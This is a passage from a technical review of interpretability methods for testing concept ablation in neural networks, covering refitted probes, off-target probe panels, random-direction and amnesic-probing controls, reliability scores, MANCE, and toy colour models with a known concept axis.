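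Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of rounds is not the number of places where a model stores a concept. Suppose S and N are independent standard normal numbers and the concept is whether S is positive. If the activation is (S, N), the first round deletes S and the loop stops. If the activation is instead (S + N, N), it contains the same information, since subtracting the second entry from the first gives S. But the probe's weights point along (1, −1), and deleting that direction leaves only S + 2N. A new probe can predict the sign of S from this with 65 per cent accuracy, so the loop needs a second round.

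The concept is equally simple in both cases, and deleting the first axis, the mean difference, would remove it from either in one step. Jin and colleagues also ran a simulation with a related concept, in which INLP stopped after one round in all 20 large-sample runs with unmixed activations but took at least two rounds in all 20 runs for each of five mixtures.

### What the larger deletions cost the model

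Jiang used INLP to choose a set of directions, deleted them while the model ran, and measured how much accuracy the model lost as a share of its margin over chance. Combining INLP with a behavioural measurement in this way is called amnesic probing. For comparison, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

In the small models, the results for parity and permutations differ sharply from those for single directions. Deleting the INLP directions reduced the margin by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. In the tenth, Mamba on parity, the margin fell by 46 per cent on average, with large differences between runs.

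The results on the bracket task are harder to interpret. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every run, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 already lowers performance by 31 to 64 per cent. Jiang therefore also compares deletions of 32 directions. Deleting 32 INLP directions lowers the transformer's performance by 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random ones. For the LSTM, deleting 32 random directions still lowers performance by 28 per cent, so the evidence from that model is weaker.

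Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Their activations have 768 dimensions.

| Model and task | Average directions deleted | Refitted probe, before and after | Loss from INLP directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parity | 140 | 98%, then 54% | 71% | 2% |
| Mamba, parity | 255 | 98%, then 64% | 89% | 1% |
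| Pythia, brackets | 256 | 99%, then 42% | 92% | 42% |
| Mamba, brackets | 256 | 99%, then 49% | 71% | 10% |

On the parity task, both models depended heavily on something in the deleted directions, but not necessarily on parity alone. The random deletions removed the same number of dimensions but not the same amount of variance, and 255 directions may carry much besides the target. Jiang claims only that the models can't solve the task without these directions, not that the computation takes place there.

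The deletions were also incomplete. A new probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs before INLP reached its limit. Jiang takes this as a sign that wider models store the target more redundantly, but given the proof by Jin and colleagues, the number of rounds can't establish that. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for Pythia on parity, and Jiang relies on the overall pattern rather than any single combination.

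One small Mamba model is an exception. After INLP removed only 23 directions, a new parity probe scored 51.4 per cent, close to chance, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The failed refit at one layer therefore didn't mean that the model had lost the ability to use the concept. It may have held parity in a nonlinear form at that layer.

### Fifty-five probes for harmfulness

Shah and colleagues also retrained their 55 harmfulness probes. For each kind of request and each layer, they deleted the original probe's weight direction and trained a new probe with the same settings. The probes read the output of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens.

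In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy fell only from about 90 to 87 per cent, and the area under the ROC curve from about 0.97 to 0.96. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, average accuracy stayed at about 89 per cent, but the average area under the curve fell from 0.98 to 0.90. The minimum was 0.35, so some of the new probes ranked prompts worse than chance.

Because the original probes had nearly identical weights, deleting one probe's direction would have made fixed probes fail in large numbers, and refitting would have restored them almost completely. The team's 18 failures are therefore compatible with harmfulness remaining readable.

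The new probes in Llama also resembled each other, with a single dimension accounting for at least 84 per cent of their total squared length in every layer. After the first shared direction was removed, the retrained probes apparently shared a second, roughly at right angles to it. These probes were linear, so their high accuracy after the deletion points more directly to another linear direction than to a nonlinear representation, which Shah and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation.

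When the probes in a panel all behave as if they detect the same concept, 55 recoveries are little more evidence than one. We also can't tell from such a panel whether the model distinguishes between kinds of harm, because each probe only had to separate one kind of harmful prompt from safe prompts, not weapons from employment scams, for example. Testing for those differences would require training probes on pairs of harmful categories and refitting them after the ablation.

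It's also uncertain what the new probes recovered, because they learned from the same small collections of prompts as the originals. Shah and colleagues used every token as an example and don't state whether they kept each prompt's tokens together when they split the data. They also combined the original probes into one classifier, which averaged only 65 per cent accuracy on two other datasets, one of harmful requests and one of school mathematics problems. The study is good evidence that retraining restores a probe's score after a single deletion, but weaker evidence that the restored score reflects harmfulness.

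### What recovery and failure establish

If a linear probe trained on the ablated activations predicts the concept well on prompts it hasn't seen, the ablation hasn't removed the concept, because removal would leave no linear probe able to predict it. The same is true if the probe only partly recovers. If its accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 50 after the ablation and rises to 70 after retraining, the ablation may have destroyed some of the information, but it hasn't removed the concept.

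If a probe trained again after the ablation recovers its accuracy, the ablation may still have caused collateral damage. Later layers can rebuild a deleted concept, so recovery at a later layer doesn't show that the concept survived at the layer where it was ablated.

If a probe trained after the ablation also fails, the result is harder to interpret than a recovery, but it still has some value. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes a model trained to keep certain features in 16 reserved dimensions. Probes trained on the other 3,056 dimensions were less accurate than before, although some information remained there. A new probe can therefore detect a real loss, but its failure is evidence of removal only for the kind of probe, the data and the layer that the researcher tried.

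Some kinds of probe can detect a concept that others miss. After the 35 rounds of INLP in *Null It Out*, the linear classifier was at chance on gender, but a small neural network still detected it with 85.0 per cent accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance. A researcher who had tried only that nonlinear probe would have wrongly concluded that nonlinear probes couldn't detect gender either.

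The amount of data also limits what a probe can find. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well classifiers could tell correct from incorrect answers using GPT-2 activations. A simple classifier based on the two class means reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. Extra dimensions can also reduce performance. A probe restricted to the 3 most useful dimensions reached 0.76, but with 32 it reached only 0.62, a decline that Cho and colleagues attribute to fitting noise in the additional dimensions. A probe retrained on a few hundred prompts and several thousand dimensions may fail for the same reason.

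A probe can also fail to detect a concept across a whole dataset but detect it in part of the data. *Null It Out* warns that a classifier may fail to detect gender in biographies from all professions but succeed when limited to nurses. Similarly, the team could find that no new probe detects harmfulness across its full set of prompts, but that one trained only on chemistry questions detects it in those questions.

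By the *LEACE* theorem, if the team deleted the mean difference, a linear probe retrained on the prompts used to estimate it should fail almost automatically. That failure confirms that the deletion worked on those prompts. To learn whether it works more widely, the team has to retrain and test the probe on prompts from other sources.

Jin and colleagues distinguish several claims researchers might make after such a test. The weakest are that the class means are equal in the sample and that one classifier failed. A stronger claim is that every linear classifier would fail, and the strongest is that the activations are statistically independent of the concept. One failed refit is evidence about the procedure that produced it and doesn't prove independence.

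### When the new probe learns the task itself

A new probe might succeed by computing the concept from other information in the activations. Activations contain a lot of information about the words in the prompt, and a sufficiently flexible probe could use that information to detect harmful requests even if the model had no concept of harm. Linear probes can do this too. For example, nesting depth in the bracket task equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can compute it from activations that hold only the two counts.

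The objection that a retrained probe may learn the concept itself is weaker when the new probe is of the same kind as the old one. A retrained linear probe is no more capable than the original, so if it can learn the concept itself, the original may have done so too. The original probe's accuracy would then have been poor evidence that the model represented the concept. The objection is much stronger when a team's linear probes fail and the team then reports recovering the concept with a large neural network.

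A common check is to train the same probe on random labels. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) combines this with two others, replacing the activations with random vectors and reducing the number of dimensions available to the probe. If the probe stays accurate with far fewer dimensions, the probe itself probably contributes little to that accuracy. Jiang moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another and trained control probes on them. The control probes' accuracy stayed within about 0.4 percentage points of the position-based baseline on all three tasks, while nearly all the real probes were close to 100 per cent.

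A control with random labels can rule out memorisation of the training examples, but not the possibility that the probe computes the concept itself. For example, a probe could compute nesting depth by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones. It would succeed on real labels and fail on shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the link between the bracket counts and the depth labels.

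Jiang ran a more convincing check with a different target, the type of the innermost bracket still open. A probe given only the current token or only the position scored about 50 per cent, which is chance, but one given the number of times each token had occurred reached 75 per cent. Jiang therefore built a test set in which these counts did not help predict the bracket type. He then trained some models to predict bracket type and others to predict nesting depth, and probed both groups for bracket type at the same positions.

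At the third of four layers, probes reached 96 per cent accuracy in transformers trained on bracket type and 54 per cent in those trained on depth. For Mamba, the figures were 80 and 50 per cent. The probes and the inputs were the same, so the difference must have come from what the models had learned. If the probes had been working out the bracket type by themselves, they should have done about equally well in both groups.

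To adapt this check to harmfulness, the team could train a classifier on the words of the prompts alone, then write harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched vocabulary, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. If a refitted probe still separates these prompts after the ablation and the word-based classifier doesn't, the surviving information is more than vocabulary.

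## Probes for other concepts and random-direction controls

Refitting shows whether a probe can still detect harmfulness after the deletion, but not what else the deletion damaged. To measure that, the team needs to test a panel of probes for other concepts and compare its deletion with others.

### Choosing the off-target concepts

A panel is most useful when it covers concepts at several distances from the target. For harmfulness, it might look like this:

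| Relation to harmfulness | Examples | What a fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Close relatives | Violence, illegality, hostility | The deleted direction overlaps with related concepts, or removing harmfulness required the loss |
| Concepts that merely co-occur with it | Chemistry, computer security, requests for instructions | The direction also carried the topics of the harmful prompts |
| Distant concepts | Past tense, the language of the text | General breakage |

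Testing only concepts that are weakly correlated with the target can make an ablation method look more specific than it is. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, removed each of 40 attributes from a vision model's representations of celebrity photographs. Each time, they measured the damage to the five other attributes most correlated with the target and to the five least correlated. When the target was "male", the most correlated attributes included wearing lipstick, wearing heavy makeup and having no beard. With their strongest method, they could keep the average loss on the least correlated attributes to 1 percentage point for 39 of the 40 targets, but they could do the same on the most correlated attributes for only 19.

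Correlations between labels are easy to compute, but they only measure how concepts are related in the dataset. The cosine between two concepts' mean differences measures how much the concepts overlap in the model's activations. The team could use both, since ablating a concept might damage any other concept that is close to it by either measure.

The same loss of signal can also change a probe's accuracy by different amounts, depending on how accurate the probe was before the deletion. Suppose a deletion halves the separation between a concept's two classes, with the same normally distributed noise as in the earlier examples. If the classes started at ±1, accuracy falls from 84 to 69 per cent, an obvious drop. If they started at ±4, it falls from almost 100 to 98 per cent, and a reader would probably conclude that the concept was unharmed. If they started at ±0.1, it falls from 54 to 52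 per cent, which is hard to tell from chance variation. The team should therefore leave out probes that barely beat chance. For very accurate probes, it should report the separation as well as the accuracy or add harder test examples.

The off-target probes need refitting too, because a fixed probe for past tense can fail through read-out disruption alone.

### When a fall belongs to the removal

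Some losses on the panel are unavoidable. Suppose a dataset of nurses and surgeons has equal numbers of men and women, and 90 per cent of the women are nurses and 90 per cent of the men are surgeons. Profession then predicts gender with 90 per cent accuracy, so no method can remove gender completely and leave profession fully readable. The same is true of linear removal, because a linear probe that scores nurses 1 and surgeons 0 would average 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, and the class means for gender would still differ.

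The conflict disappears if half of the nurses and half of the surgeons are women. Profession then provides no information about gender, so removing gender doesn't require a profession probe's accuracy to fall, and any drop is collateral damage.

The same reasoning applies when one concept is a kind of another. A probe that separates weapons requests from harmless prompts detects harmfulness in a subset of cases, so it has to fail if harmfulness is gone. But removing harmfulness doesn't have to break a probe that separates weapons requests from employment scams, because both are harmful. If that probe also fails, the deletion removed more than harmfulness.

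In both examples, holding the target concept constant helps distinguish collateral damage from concept removal. The team can test its violence probe only on harmless texts, for instance by comparing accounts of battles with accounts of harvests. If the probe still performs worse after ablation, the loss is collateral damage. A loss that appears only when violence and harmfulness vary together may be a proper part of removing harmfulness.

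If harmfulness is defined as partly consisting of violence, ablating harmfulness should also remove some information about violence, even among harmless texts. That definition is legitimate, but it changes the target, so the team would have to put violence on the target panel and accept that the ablation is incomplete if violence remains readable. The team can't count violence as off-target when the probe survives and as part of harmfulness when the probe fails. It has to justify its choice from the definition of the concept and the composition of the data, before it knows which probes failed.

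### Accurate probes that read a correlate

This reasoning assumes that the violence probe captures the concept of violence. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke show that high accuracy is poor evidence of this. They built probes to exploit spurious correlations instead of the intended concept, and these were nearly as accurate as standard probes. They argue that an ordinary probe is more likely to capture such correlations than to represent only its intended concept.

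A probe for an off-target concept can falsely indicate damage if it relies on a correlated feature. Suppose 90 per cent of the violent texts in the training data are harmful and 90 per cent of the non-violent ones are harmless. A violence probe that relies only on harmfulness will score 90 per cent. Deleting harmfulness reduces its accuracy to chance, although the model may have lost no information about violence. Conversely, a violence probe that relies on the vocabulary of war reporting may stay accurate after a deletion that destroyed the model's representation of violence.

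Canby and colleagues reduce this risk by training their evaluation probes on data in which the target and off-target concepts are statistically independent. In the example, the team would select texts so that half of the violent ones and half of the non-violent ones are harmful. A probe that detects only harmfulness would score 50 per cent on these texts even before the deletion, so the team could identify it. Balancing the data works only for correlates that someone has identified and labelled, so it can't guarantee that a probe detects the intended concept.

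### Scoring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues turn the two panels into scores between 0 and 1. Both scores use the total variation distance δ between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a concept with k possible values, the completeness of a removal on one example is

c = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(P′, U)

where P′ is the set of probabilities that the target probe assigns after the intervention and U is an even split over the k values. With two values, this is the 1 − 2δ from the introduction. The selectivity for an off-target concept is

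s = 1 − δ(Q′, Q)/m

where Q and Q′ are the off-target probe's probabilities before and after the intervention, and m is the largest distance from Q that is possible. For a yes-or-no concept, m is the larger of the two original probabilities. Canby and colleagues average both scores over examples, average selectivity over off-target concepts, and combine the results C and S into a reliability score, the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S).

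Suppose after the deletion, the harmfulness probe assigns a prompt probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The distance from an even split is 0.2, so completeness is 0.6. If the violence probe moves from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is 0.63. It is low when either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0 if the target probe was certain to begin with.

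Selectivity counts every change as damage, even an improvement. If the violence probe had moved from 0.6 to 0.9 on the correct answer because the deletion removed interference, its selectivity would be only 0.5. The average across concepts can also hide a severe loss in one of them. If nine off-target concepts score 1 and a tenth scores 0, the average is 0.9, so the team should report each concept separately.

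The experiments used BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the only off-target concept was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Canby and colleagues compared two methods that remove the target with four that replace its value, turning singular into plural. RLACE, a removal method, searches for a small set of dimensions whose deletion defeats the best linear classifier. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes activations across their boundaries. The other three, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe. In the final layer, each at its most reliable setting, the methods scored as follows:

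| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Replaces, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Every method has a setting for its strength, such as the number of directions it deletes or how far it pushes the representation. Beyond some strength, selectivity drops and reliability either stops improving or declines. Because of this trade-off, a team can't report completeness from a strong setting and selectivity from a weak one. The best method also depended on the layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

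The low completeness of the removal methods is harder to interpret. INLP scores 0.33 and AlterRep scores 1.00, even though they use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because every sentence has a singular or plural subject, so the evaluation probes were never trained on anything like an activation with the number removed. The scoring may also contribute. A replacement succeeds if it pushes an activation anywhere well past the probe's boundary, but a removal has to leave the activation almost exactly on it. A score of 0.33 from fixed probes therefore doesn't prove that two-thirds of the information survived.

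The even split is a questionable goal when a concept is rare. If 90 per cent of the prompts are harmless, a probe with no information about harmfulness might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to match that rate. The intervention's completeness would then be 0.2, even though the removal was perfect. Canby and colleagues recommend comparing the probe's output with the distribution of labels instead when an intervention is meant to remove a concept. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts also avoids the problem.

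Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, apply the same three measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Instead of using a probe to choose the change, their method moves the activation in whatever direction raises the model's score for one next word ("are") relative to another ("is"). They report higher reliability than earlier methods on two sets of grammatical tests. The measures can therefore be used on larger and newer models than BERT, but the method replaces a concept's value, so we can't tell from its results how well deleting the concept would work.

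### The two controls of amnesic probing

Probes on an off-target panel test only the concepts chosen for the panel. Amnesic probing, which Jiang used, assesses collateral damage from the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method, with two controls, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used INLP to delete grammatical information from BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

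The first control deletes the same number of directions as the targeted deletion, but chooses them at random. If this does as much harm as the targeted deletion, there is no evidence that the model was using the target concept. The second control restores the true label. Elazar and colleagues attached a 32-number vector to each ablated activation to represent the correct value of the deleted property, such as "noun", and trained these vectors and the final prediction step. If the model recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss, and if it doesn't, the deletion removed something else as well.

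BERT originally predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly. Accuracy fell to 61.9 per cent after INLP deleted 264 directions for coarse parts of speech. Deleting random directions instead left it at 89.7 per cent, and restoring the labels after INLP raised it to 97.3 per cent, so the deletion passed both controls. For syntactic dependencies (each word's grammatical role), INLP deleted 738 directions and accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent. But deleting random directions reduced it almost as far, to 12.3 per cent, and restoring the labels after INLP raised it only to 73.8 per cent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that INLP deleted other features along with the dependencies, partly because it deleted so many directions.

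The second control is more lenient than it looks, because the extra training and the labels help even an undamaged model. When Elazar and colleagues gave both to the original BERT, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, so the proper benchmark is about 97 or 98 per cent rather than 94. For fine-grained parts of speech, the restored accuracy of 92.7 per cent is close to 94 but about 5 points below the proper benchmark. The control also can't detect the loss of anything the task doesn't require or the model can work around once it has the label.

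In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with three deletion methods. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly.

| Property deleted | Method | Directions | Targeted deletion | Random deletion | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
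| Dependencies | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Dependencies | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |
| Fine parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 92.2 |
| Fine parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Coarse parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| Coarse parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
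| Coarse parts of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the directions INLP found, so INLP failed the random-direction control. Mean projection and LEACE passed this control in all three cases, and performance recovered more fully with them than with INLP when the labels were restored.

INLP's two failures need careful interpretation because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Deleting 779 random directions removes everything, and deleting 765 leaves three dimensions. INLP's directions presumably overlap, so deleting the same number of them removes less. At this scale, the control compares a nearly empty activation with an empty one. The result also depends on when INLP stops. Fine-grained part of speech is one of the two failures, but INLP passed the control for it in the original experiment,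 where it deleted 585 directions. Accuracy was 12.3 per cent after INLP and 56.5 per cent after random deletion.

After INLP, mean projection and LEACE, a new linear probe for dependencies scored close to the 11.4 per cent expected from always guessing the most common label. It scored 9.7 per cent after INLP and 14.3 per cent after each of the other two. But BERT's word prediction fell by 85 points after INLP, 15 after mean projection and 7 after LEACE. Some of INLP's extra harm may come from removing nonlinear information about dependencies that the other methods left behind, but much of it is probably collateral damage. A researcher who had used only INLP would have greatly overestimated how much BERT relies on dependencies.

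### Why random directions are easy to beat

Deleting a single random direction has the opposite problem, because it does almost nothing. The expected overlap is only 1/n in a space of n dimensions, or between 0.02 and 0.2 per cent in Henry's 29 models.

Henry divided the effect of deleting each concept's direction by the effect of deleting random directions and found a median ratio of 2,552. This ratio mostly reflects the model's width. If deleting a concept's direction removes 66.3 per cent of the separation and deleting a random direction removes 1/n of it, the ratio is 0.663n, where n is the number of dimensions. That is about 340 for a model with 512 dimensions and 3,400 for one with 5,120, even though deleting the concept's direction removes the same share of the separation in both. In Henry's data, the ratio grew almost in proportion to width, with an exponent of 1.015.

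In a pilot with seven concepts, the Gemma models had the highest such ratio of any group, which Henry took as a sign that they encode concepts more precisely. In the full study, they had the lowest. Henry no longer takes either result as evidence of how precisely these models encode concepts, and attributes both to poor estimates of their concept directions.

One way to avoid the dependence on width is to count how often deleting the concept's direction reduces the separation more than deleting random directions does. It had a larger effect than deleting any of ten random directions in all 472 concept-model pairs that Henry compared. However, Henry had first excluded 21 pairs, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which deleting the concept's direction did not reduce the separation at all. If these pairs count as failures, the success rate across all 493 pairs is about 96 per cent.

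Even if deleting the team's direction damages the harmfulness probes more than deleting any of the random directions tested, this doesn't show that the direction carries only harmfulness. It might actually encode computer security, a topic that is common in the team's harmful prompts and rare in its harmless ones. Deleting it would still damage the probes far more than deleting a random direction, because the same is true of almost any direction that carries information the probes use.

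### Stronger comparisons

A more demanding control deletes the directions of other real concepts. The team could estimate directions for formality, computer security and requests for instructions in the same way as for harmfulness, delete each in turn, and test every concept's probes after each deletion. If the harmfulness direction is specific, deleting it should damage the harmfulness probes much more than the others. If deleting "requests for instructions" also makes 18 of the 20 harmfulness probes fail, the original failures were poor evidence about harmfulness in particular.

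Shuffled labels test the procedure that produced the direction. The team randomly relabels its prompts as harmful or harmless, computes a new mean difference, deletes that direction, and repeats this many times. The shuffled classes differ only by sampling noise, which is largest where the activations vary most, so deleting these directions tends to remove more variance than deleting purely random ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The average variance is about 2 along a random direction and about 50 along a shuffled-label direction. If deleting the real direction does no more harm than deleting the shuffled ones, the real labels did not add to the damage.

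Matching the variance directly, as Jiang did, serves a similar purpose and gives closer control. It may not be enough under zero ablation, because two directions can have the same variance but very different averages, and deleting the one with the larger average shifts the activations further. The team should therefore match the average squared size of the deleted component, or use mean ablation for both the target and the controls.

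*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) is mainly about which layers change during fine-tuning, but in an appendix Billa uses LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT, one layer at a time, with an energy-matched random control and tests of specificity. Erasing negation at layer 11 reduced the distance between minimal pairs by 0.099 on a relative scale, compared with 0.001 for the random control. For entailment at layer 3, the difference between erasure and the control was negligible (0.001 against −0.004). LEACE selects the direction that separates the two classes, so it is almost certain to have some advantage over random directions on this measure.

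The behavioural checks were harder to pass. Billa used five tasks to test whether each erasure affected what it should and left the rest alone, and 8 of 11 checks succeeded. The other three failed for different reasons:

- One task asked BERT to fill in "not" or "never" in simple template sentences. BERT scored 96.3 per cent, and Billa considers the task too easy to reveal a loss. There was plenty of room for the score to fall, so the likelier difficulty is that BERT's preference for the right word was strong enough to survive a substantial weakening.
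- Another task asked BERT to rank pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Erasing negation reduced accuracy from 59 to 45.7 per cent at layer 6 but improved it at some other layers, possibly by removing misleading similarities. Averaged over the deeper layers, the effect had the wrong sign.
- The third check measured how similar the activations remained overall after entailment was erased. Billa reports that the cosine similarity fell below the limit of 0.95 at three of the 12 layers. However, the three values given are 0.941, 0.953 and 0.964, and only the first is below the limit.

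These explanations are plausible, but Billa offers them for checks that had already failed, and nobody examines as closely whether the eight successes might be misleading. The negation task could have succeeded or failed depending on which layers went into the average. Billa treats the erasure results only as supporting evidence.

### Keeping activations close to natural ones

An intervention can also cause collateral damage by producing activations unlike any that the model computes from real text. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural activations lie on a manifold, a thin, curved region of activation space. If so, an edit that stays on the manifold should harm other concepts less than an equally effective edit that leaves it.

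Their method, MANCE, makes many small edits to each activation:

1. It trains a nonlinear probe for the target concept and computes the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
2. It finds the nearest natural activations and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. It keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those local directions, giving more weight to those with more natural variation.
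4. It moves the activation a short way, limited to a fraction of the average distance to its neighbours, and repeats the process, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

Avitan and colleagues tested it on 39 combinations of 13 language models and three target concepts, each paired with one off-target concept: gender with profession, safety with helpfulness, and sycophancy with answer preference. They set a limit on how much accuracy the off-target probe could lose and chose the strongest erasure within that limit. To measure leakage, they trained a new nonlinear probe for the target and calculated how many percentage points more accurate it was than always guessing the most common label.

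The most relevant comparison is between MANCE++, the strongest version, and a version that takes unrestricted steps. Both start with LEACE and a second deletion that makes the two classes vary in more similar ways. The table gives the average leakage, with the number of combinations that stayed within the limit in brackets.

| Permitted off-target loss | Restricted steps | Unrestricted steps |
|---|---|---|
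| 1 point | 1.6 (33 of 39) | 5.7 (20 of 39) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37 of 39) | 9.8 (30 of 39) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38 of 39) | 10.0 (32 of 39) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39 of 39) | 9.8 (33 of 39) |

The restricted version removed more of the target and stayed within the limit more often. The true gap is probably larger than the difference between the averages, because each average leaves out combinations where the method did too much damage.

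Avitan and colleagues attribute the gain to the manifold, but the two versions also differ in step size. The restricted version chooses a step size for each activation according to how close its neighbours are, while the unrestricted version uses the same step size for all activations. Part of the gain may come from avoiding steps that are too large for particular activations. Testing a version with unrestricted directions and individual step sizes would separate the two explanations. As Avitan and colleagues acknowledge, the results cover only the listed off-target concepts. The results also come from probes on edited activations, not from the behaviour of a model using them.

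The results suggest a quick check for a team that deletes a single direction. The team can measure the distance from each ablated activation to the nearest natural activations and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring natural activations. If the ablated activations lie much further out and all the off-target probes have lost accuracy, the team should repeat the test with mean ablation, which usually moves activations less, before concluding that the model stored all those concepts along the deleted direction.

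## Models in which the concept's location is known

The team in the 20-probe case can't check its interpretation of the 18 failures, because nobody knows where its model stores harmfulness or what else should get worse when the team deletes the direction. In a small model built for the purpose, a researcher can decide before training where the model stores a concept. The researcher can then calculate which inputs the model should handle worse after the deletion and by how much, and any further loss is collateral damage.

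### A colour model with red on one axis

Fraser and Wielopolski did this with the colour networks described in the introduction. Each network encodes a colour's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1, as an activation with four entries. A decoder reconstructs the colour values from the activation. The network scales every activation to length 1, so the colours lie on a sphere, and each entry is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the corresponding axis.

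During training, a penalty of 1 minus the activation's cosine with the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) pulled colours labelled "red" towards that direction. A second penalty kept activations from crowding together. The labels were few and deliberately unreliable. Pure red received the label 8 per cent of the time, and less red colours received it less often, so a run used about 83 red labels among 96,064 training samples. About 108 other labels drew vivid colours towards the first two axes, which arranged the hues in a circle. This made the results easier to plot, but suppression was also selective in a network trained without these extra labels.

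Fraser and Wielopolski compared suppression, which projects out red at run time, with weight deletion, which zeroes the weights of red's axis. They predicted the error for pure red, measured as the average squared difference between the true and reconstructed values:

- Pure red lies entirely on its axis, so suppression leaves (0, 0, 0, 0). If the decoder then falls back on middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the error is 1/4.
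- Weight deletion takes effect before the network scales activations to length 1. The scaling magnifies whatever little remains of red, and the decoder receives what is in effect a random colour. The average squared difference between a random number from 0 to 1 and either endpoint is 1/3, so the error should be 1/3.

They ran both deletions on two designs, one that let other colours share red's axis and one that reserved it for red.

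| Design | Deletion | Predicted error for red | Error for red | Error for cyan | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis not reserved | Suppression | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Axis not reserved | Weight deletion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Axis reserved | Suppression | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Axis reserved | Weight deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

R² is the proportion of the variation in error between colours explained by their similarity to red. The error for lime, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00 in all four cases. Some of the measured errors exceed the values of 1/4 and 1/3 that Fraser and Wielopolski call theoretical bounds. Both values are estimates that depend on what the decoder does with an activation that has lost its red component, and the estimate for weight deletion was more accurate.

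### Why orange should suffer and cyan should not

Suppression moves an activation by a distance equal to its cosine with red. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the reconstructed colour shifts in proportion, and the resulting squared error grows with the square of the cosine. This error should therefore be half as large as red's for a colour whose activation is 45 degrees from red, a quarter as large at 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees. Orange is close to red, so it should degrade somewhat. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a plainer account of the same experiments, reports this pattern, with damage fading smoothly as colours become less warm.

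Cyan survived because the suppression was one-sided. The code in *Experiment 2.4.1*, one of the project's published notebooks, acts only on activations within 90 degrees of red, and cyan lies at the opposite end of red's axis. The rule for orange does not explain cyan's survival, because cyan's cosine with red is close to −1 and its squared cosine is close to 1. Ordinary directional ablation would therefore harm cyan as much as red. Fraser and Wielopolski describe the 90-degree restriction in an appendix, but the formula in their main text is that of ordinary directional ablation. A reader who implemented only the main formula would probably damage cyan and might wrongly blame the network.

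The team in the 20-probe case used ordinary directional ablation, which removes both positive and negative values along a direction. If texts such as safety warnings have strongly negative values along the harmfulness direction, ablation will remove as much from their representations as from those of harmful requests. The off-target panel should therefore cover such texts.

### How much the R² values support

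Fraser and Wielopolski compared the errors with a hand-built score of how similar two colours are in hue, saturation and brightness, not with the measured cosines. They assumed that training had placed similar colours at small angles to each other. A high R² supports both that assumption and the geometric rule, but if R² had been low, they could not have told which had failed.

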